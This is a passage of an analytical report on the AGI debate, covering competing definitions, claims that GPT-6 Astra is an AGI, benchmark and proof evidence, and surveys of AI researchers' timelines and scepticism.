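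This is a strong objection to promises about AGI, but a vague term can still mark a real difference. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. A chess program is just as clearly different from a machine that could do nearly every office job. A precise definition can also be a poor one. The profit test is the most exact of the three, but a narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements could pass it.

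Vagueness causes more trouble in borderline cases, and today's leading models are borderline. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting something specific, such as a machine doing a named range of jobs as well as the people who now do them.

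### What remains if the word changes

The December argument over generality was mostly about words. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can learn a very wide range of tasks, that no finite system can master every possible task, and that machines already beat us at some. LeCun told Fridman that he would be happy with the term "human-level intelligence". At Meta he preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. If both men said "human-level", they would have little left to argue about over whether people are general.

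They would still disagree about how soon machines will reach that level. On the podcast, LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", whereas by May Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years. They agree more about methods than the tone of the exchange suggests. According to Fortune (2026), neither thought at Davos that today's language models would be enough.

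LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialised doesn't support his view that AGI is further away. If humans can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks, a machine has to do only that fraction to match them.

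## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already exists, which would settle the question of whether it is achievable. In September, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made much the same claim about a single model, GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the four academics, the two executives did not set out a standard that others could dispute.

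### The standard in *Nature*

The commentary informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Chen et al. concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases. They then consider what evidence of general intelligence we accept in a person. Johnson explains that they don't expect a machine to know everything or master every task because nobody expects that of a colleague. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or surpass people.

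When they wrote, machines were doing well even on Turing's original test. In March 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged real humans to be.

Daily Nous and its readers quote several of the commentary's replies to objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Language models hallucinate | People have false memories and biases too, and often state them with confidence |
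| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year |
| They have no model of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances |

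The reply about learning is the weakest. It assumes that skill is what matters, but by Chollet's definition the player who needed ten years is the less intelligent one. The reply about hallucination is true, but one reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which questions she is likely to get wrong. A language model's errors are harder to anticipate, which makes them more harmful.

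Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the reply about bodies. The commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but calls it "anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that involve movement. Chen and the others can resolve this tension only by denying that controlling a body is a cognitive task, which researchers who study movement would dispute.

The commentary also sets aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, calling it too disconnected from most discussion of AI. LeCun had publicly defended that view less than two months earlier.

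*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the commentary slips from general intelligence to AGI. This matters because many people take "AGI" to mean a machine that could do most paid work. Chen and the others do not claim that, and they say that profitability is not part of intelligence.

### The replies that *Nature* published

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objected to treating people and language models as black boxes and judging both by their outputs. We do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no explanation for it that rivals intelligence. A language model's behaviour does have a rival explanation, because engineers built the model to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept a claim of AGI only if this known mechanism could not fully account for the system's behaviour.

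No machine could pass that test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. People might fail it too if neuroscientists worked out how the brain produces thought, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also does very little to explain why it can solve an olympiad problem. Bergen admits that researchers do not understand why these systems succeeded.

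In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus make the more practical objection that high benchmark scores do not show flexibility in the real world. They compare the models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had not seen before, without grasping anything more general.

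Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, so a test that scored only verdicts would have missed how they differed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

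Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of redefining AGI, in some cases by reducing it to economically useful work. The term's history does not support this accusation. When Gubrud first used the term in 1997, he meant machines that could replace people in industrial and military operations, which is close to the economic definition.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang had already announced AGI once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company had to last forever. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). In his September post about Astra, Huang did not repeat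 the billion-dollar test or propose another.

Brockman was more tentative. In the spring he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to thinking AGI had arrived, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected the first AGI to be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. At Astra's launch on 3 September he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

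OpenAI had reasons to be vague about AGI, since an earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to it. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the contract no longer depended on the term, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said the same a few days earlier (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

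### Astra and the proposed tests

Since neither executive had offered a test, the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. It published the comparison on 10 September. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | What it involves | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
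| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Workflows with many steps | 41.4% |
| Imitation game | Passing for a person in typed conversation | Earlier GPT models only |
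| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers cannot account for | Earlier GPT models only |

Most of these tests have no pass mark for general intelligence, so it is hard to say which ones Astra passed. It clearly beat the human standard on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning, and it left little of FrontierMath unsolved, but it failed more than half of AutomationBench. The imitation game evidence comes from older models. That evidence is probably good enough, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at conversation, but applying it to Astra is an inference.

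Some of the other tests need a robot. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine must go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model cannot attempt without a body. Those who think Hawking's example shows that intelligence does not depend on embodiment will not count this against the model, but it is a large gap under Gubrud's definition.

The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was an AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The society distinguished between direct results, estimates, results for earlier systems and abilities that nobody had tested comparably, which avoids treating a missing test as a failed one. The research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI after looking at how it learns, collaborates and builds tools, but conceded that its learning lasts only for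 a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable.

### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to a test he had devised in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. It consists of ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
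2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
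7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the ten are prize-level tasks, so a system that scores eight must do at least one thing that almost no human ever does. Chen and colleagues deliberately left that kind of achievement out of their standard.

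There is a good case that Astra can do the video game task, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler than commercial ones. It can also do at least some of the tenth task, since OpenAI used it to formalise a major proof. The evidence on legal work is much weaker. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a researcher at Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, who praised Astra for exposing unsupported assumptions, but the quotation comes from OpenAI's announcement. High scores on programming benchmarks do not show that a model can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Even with credit for all four tasks, Astra would be only halfway to the threshold.

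### Ten abilities worth 10% each

Krakauer observes that people who debate general intelligence in AI have mostly ignored the research on human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental skills. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

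The first two columns of figures below are their scores. The third belongs to an invented model.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 | 7 |
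| Vision | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **82%** |

The invented model could not remember a colleague's name, yesterday's meeting or a correction from another conversation an hour earlier, yet it scores 82%, which sounds close to human. The total doesn't reflect this weakness because the ten scores are added, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying the scores instead would give zero.

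Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for AGI, which excludes such a model but makes the standard very strict. Their tests include calculus, musical judgement and reaction times. A deaf person would lose the points for hearing, but nobody would say that deaf people lack general intelligence. Even the zero for memory is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on IQ tests.

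The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, but anyone can run the tests, and the result for a newer model would depend heavily on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its network or in a "scratchpad" of written notes. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tasks test only behaviour, such as sticking to a user's corrections over time, so a model that keeps good notes might pass them.

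### New proofs and the systems behind them

AI has now helped solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for generations. These results are the best evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence about Astra, because most of them came from other systems.

| Result in autumn 2026 | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| A better result on the gaps between prime numbers | People working with GPT-6 Astra |
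| Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force | An unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra; Astra then formalised and checked the proof |
| Proof that they can do so with no outside force | The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy use of AI |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Anthropic's model Claude |

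The AGI Society pointed out, when discussing the first Navier–Stokes proof, that Astra does not necessarily have an ability just because several systems have it between them. Huang and Brockman were talking about the system OpenAI sells, though the company may well own a more general one.

People also contributed to some of these results, and it is not always clear how much. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the model still completed an extremely hard proof, but it did not find the method by itself.

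Early in 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical successes, noting that some of the problems it had solved were merely obscure and that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. The first point does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous. The second may still hold, but much excellent human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways. These proofs arguably reach the highest of the three tiers in the *Nature* commentary, which treated that tier as unnecessary.

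### Jagged ability

Astra's results are very uneven. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes as a test of automating a multi-step workflow. Without a human score, 41.4% is hard to judge. But office workers manage such workflows every day, and very few of them could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems.

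Progress is also uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On programming, Astra scored two points higher than Sol while using a third as much text. Anyone who thinks Astra is an AGI but Sol was not therefore has to point to something this index does not measure, such as learning unfamiliar games or operating a computer.

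In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes failures that have persisted as the models improved. A model may answer a question perfectly but struggle when it is reworded. People do this too, but rarely with questions they find easy. For an employer, this unreliability can matter more than the average score, because somebody has to check all the work when nobody can predict which parts will be wrong.

### Three definitions, three verdicts

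People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about whether Astra is an AGI.

| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and the others: it gives the evidence of general intelligence that we accept in people | Yes | It converses well and performs at expert level in several fields |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: it gets full marks on ten human abilities | Almost certainly not | It would need a perfect score on everything, including long-term memory |
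| OpenAI's charter: it is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Its scores on office tasks are middling, and they do not compare it with workers across the economy |

OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with experienced professionals on the kind of work those professionals are paid to do. A GDPval result would help in judging whether Astra meets the third definition, but OpenAI did not report one, according to EconoTimes (2026).

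In June 2026, before Astra's release, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had found a similar split. It used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on performance supported the claim. The claim did not hold under definitions based on human mental tests, efficient learning or DeepMind's levels, and it was undecided under the economic definitions because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers. Astra has since made the result for efficient learning much less clear.

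### What a fair ruling needs

That paper proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI without declaring any of them the true one. Every definition goes through the same steps, and its hidden assumptions must be stated. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort the humans and the AI may use. Differences in permitted help and effort changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

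The procedure also includes questions about who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify it and who may change it later. Huang's claim does badly on these questions. His company sold OpenAI the processors, and the post announcing AGI also mentioned that 400,000 more were on the way. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that Huang had recently said AGI does not matter. Brockman was judging his own company's product.

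Critics have interests too. Marcus helped to write the ten tasks. He also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which has 33 authors, and cited it in his reply to *Nature*. He has a bet and a long public record of scepticism to defend. These interests don't make his criteria wrong, just as Huang's sales don't make Astra less capable. Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks almost two years before Astra came out, so they couldn't have tailored the list to its weaknesses.

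The procedure still needs outside testing, because one person designed it, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. But its main requirements are sensible and would not be hard to meet in Astra's case. Independent testers could run GDPval, the ten tasks and Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on the version of Astra that customers use, with the memory they get, and publish the failures along with the scores.

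## What surveys of AI researchers found

A few well-known people argued in public about whether Astra is an AGI. Surveys give some idea of how common their views are among AI researchers. Very few researchers seem to think AGI is impossible, and most think it will take more than larger versions of present systems. They disagree widely about when it will arrive, and changing the wording of the question can shift their estimates by half a century.

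### How many think AGI is impossible

The most direct evidence comes from a small survey by the online publication Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that between 1 and 9 October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was first trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% said AGI cannot be achieved.

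That 3.9% is four of the 103 respondents. If the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 10%, and the share who think AGI already exists could be from 15% to 31%. But they may not be a random sample. Playtech gives no response rate, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer.

A much larger survey provides a rough upper limit. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.

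One of their questions was whether AGI is inevitable. Tech Brew (2025), apparently reporting on the same survey, says that 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible should have disagreed, so probably no more than about a quarter of the respondents held that view. The figure is likely to be much lower, because people who think AGI is possible could also disagree if they thought war, regulation or a lack of money might prevent it.

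### What AAAI's 76% means

The best-known evidence of scepticism among researchers comes from a survey on a different question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people replied, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. The report's introduction does not give the number of people AAAI invited.

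Of the respondents who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. That group may have been far smaller than the full 475 respondents, because people could choose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only about 55%, or roughly 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning.

Some headlines overstated the survey results. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented a majority view as a consensus. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* implied that researchers wanted to abandon the current approach, but someone who thinks scaling is not enough may still expect today's models to be part of AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the result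 more accurately, as doubt about scaling existing systems.

The 76% result does not show that most AI researchers doubt AGI is possible at all. Even the stronger headlines were about present methods, though a reader could easily misread them that way. LeCun and Barry Smith, who disagree about whether AGI is feasible, could both have given the majority answer.

Other answers suggest that many of the doubters thought a particular technique was missing. When AAAI asked how much of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, 61.8% said at least half. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Both answers are about how to build such a machine, which suggests that the people who gave them think it can be built.

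In the Cybernews survey, some respondents who doubted present methods still gave very early dates for AGI. Overall, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said present methods might be enough and 19.4% said they are enough. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since the survey had 103 respondents, at least 19 must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

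### The year when machines can do every task

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. They had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, assume that science would continue without major disruption, and consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

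This standard is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI. A machine that matched people at all office work but could not install the wiring in a house, another of the survey's milestones, would not meet it. A researcher could therefore expect AGI well before the date they gave AI Impacts.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Portfolio (2026) reports that the year was 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For this survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,052 (10%) replied. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

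Published figures for the same survey round sometimes differ slightly. Grace and colleagues usually give the 2022 result as 2060, but in one place they put it 37 years away, or 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding, and it explains why some accounts have the date moving by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 and others imply 12.

None of these years is the one that a typical researcher named. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Suppose there are only three researchers:

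| Researcher | Chance by 2035 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2028 |
| B | 40% | 2045 |
| C | 20% | 2090 |
| Average curve | 50% | 2035 |

The headline figure would be 2035, although the middle researcher said 2045. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging involve judgement. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 the "median estimate", which sounds like the middle researcher's answer.

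The curves also cannot represent certainty that no machine will ever do every human task, because AI Impacts used gamma distributions, a family of curves that always rise towards 100%. The survey therefore cannot show how many researchers are certain of this.

### How the wording moves the date

In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the participants for the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's forecast reached 50% in 2040, and the second group's in 2057. These are two ways of asking for the same information, but the 17-year gap between the results is larger than the change in the headline forecast between 2022 and 2023.

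A second difference is larger still. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts for a 50% chance were:

- 2136 in the 2016 survey, 75 years later than for every task
- 2164 in 2022, 104 years later
- 2116 in 2023, 69 years later
- 2098 in 2024, 56 years later

This order makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, and coordinating them is a task too. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

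AI Impacts gave many of its questions to random subsets of participants. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves to produce this result. But random groups of that size should hold much the same opinions, which means the gap almost certainly comes from the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the question about occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks. They mention that only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, participants also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought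 of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking half the participants about all occupations first.

Most researchers probably don't have a considered date in mind until somebody asks for one, and the question affects what they think about when they work it out. People can quote the latest survey to argue either that AGI is near, using its 2042 date, or that it is far off, using its 2098 date.

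Comparisons between rounds are more trustworthy because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Forecasts for both tasks and occupations moved earlier in every round from 2022 onwards, but showed no clear trend before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that re-questioned some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

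AI Impacts also asked about superintelligence, the third stage of the model. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would be within 30 years.

### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that round, a system counted as AGI if it was on sale to customers, outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical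 occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047.

The experts gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives this century, and quoting the date alone omits that condition. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. On the same condition, they thought it 75% likely by 2065, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, though this is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

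The definition probably explains much of the difference from the Cybernews survey. A system could do a wide range of tasks as well as a well-trained person and still be worse than the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and editors at their own work.

It is harder to explain why the panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042. LEAP's standard excludes physical work and allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person, so in most respects it is easier to meet. The panel also answered more than a year later, when AI systems were much better. One possible reason is that the institute asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The reaction to Astra suggests that agreement could come years after the technology.

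### The results side by side

For AI Impacts, the first year in the last column is for every task and the second for every occupation.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Authors of AI papers | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do it all better and more cheaply? | 2061; 2136 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 authors | The same | 2059 or 2060; 2164 |
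| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors, of about 20,000 invited | The same | 2047; 2116 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors, of 99,516 invited | Will AI research inevitably lead to AGI? | 51% yes, 24% no |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors, of 19,874 invited | As in 2016 | 2042; 2098 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 people, though perhaps fewer for this question | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
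| LEAP | April–May 2026 | A standing panel | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when? | 80% chance; 2050 if so |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | When will AGI exist? | 22.3% already, 3.9% never |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | The same | Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | 52.4% yes |

### Who is missing

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. AI Impacts finds participants through conferences and journals, where these companies have been publishing less and less, according to Portfolio. The missing researchers know the most about unreleased models, and they have careers and often money at stake in the technology.

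Surveys that include few researchers from AI companies may produce later forecast dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical that AI research by AI would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how large the difference is, but most respondents to the AAAI survey and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues were academics.

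Scientists and philosophers outside AI are missing too, and they have made most of the arguments that AGI is impossible or infeasible. A physicist like Penrose or a philosopher like Dreyfus would not normally be on a list of authors from AI conferences. People who think machines can never match human intelligence are also less likely to make a career of AI. The 3.9% in the Cybernews survey is therefore an estimate for people who write AI papers, not for scientists in general.

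In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. More than half of the respondents to the AAAI survey were in North America, so a different mix of countries might have produced a different result.

Thomas Dietterich, one of the 24 researchers behind AAAI's report, declined AI Impacts' 2023 invitation to take part in its survey because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities and dates treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

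Grace and colleagues agree that experts in AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting, and say that their results are not a reliable guide to the truth. They also checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but it cannot show that the people who ignored the invitation, nine out of ten in the latest round, think the same as those who accepted it.

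### How quickly the answers age

AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey 21 months after researchers answered it. They answered in the same month that OpenAI announced o3's results on Chollet's first test, long before AI systems proved any famous conjecture. The answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey are even older.

Even new forecasts can quickly go out of date. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the LEAP experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

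AI also advanced faster in mathematics than the panel expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in 2025 its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in the autumn of 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem and then the Riemann hypothesis. The early result does not prove that the 60% forecast was wrong, but anyone who relied on the 2040 date would have been off by well over a decade.

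Researchers have also sometimes been too optimistic. Of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, the expected date moved later for 15 and earlier for three. AGI will therefore not necessarily arrive earlier than the surveys suggest. There is also little evidence of what researchers think now, because Cybernews was the only one of these organisations to run a survey after Astra's release, and it asked 103 people.
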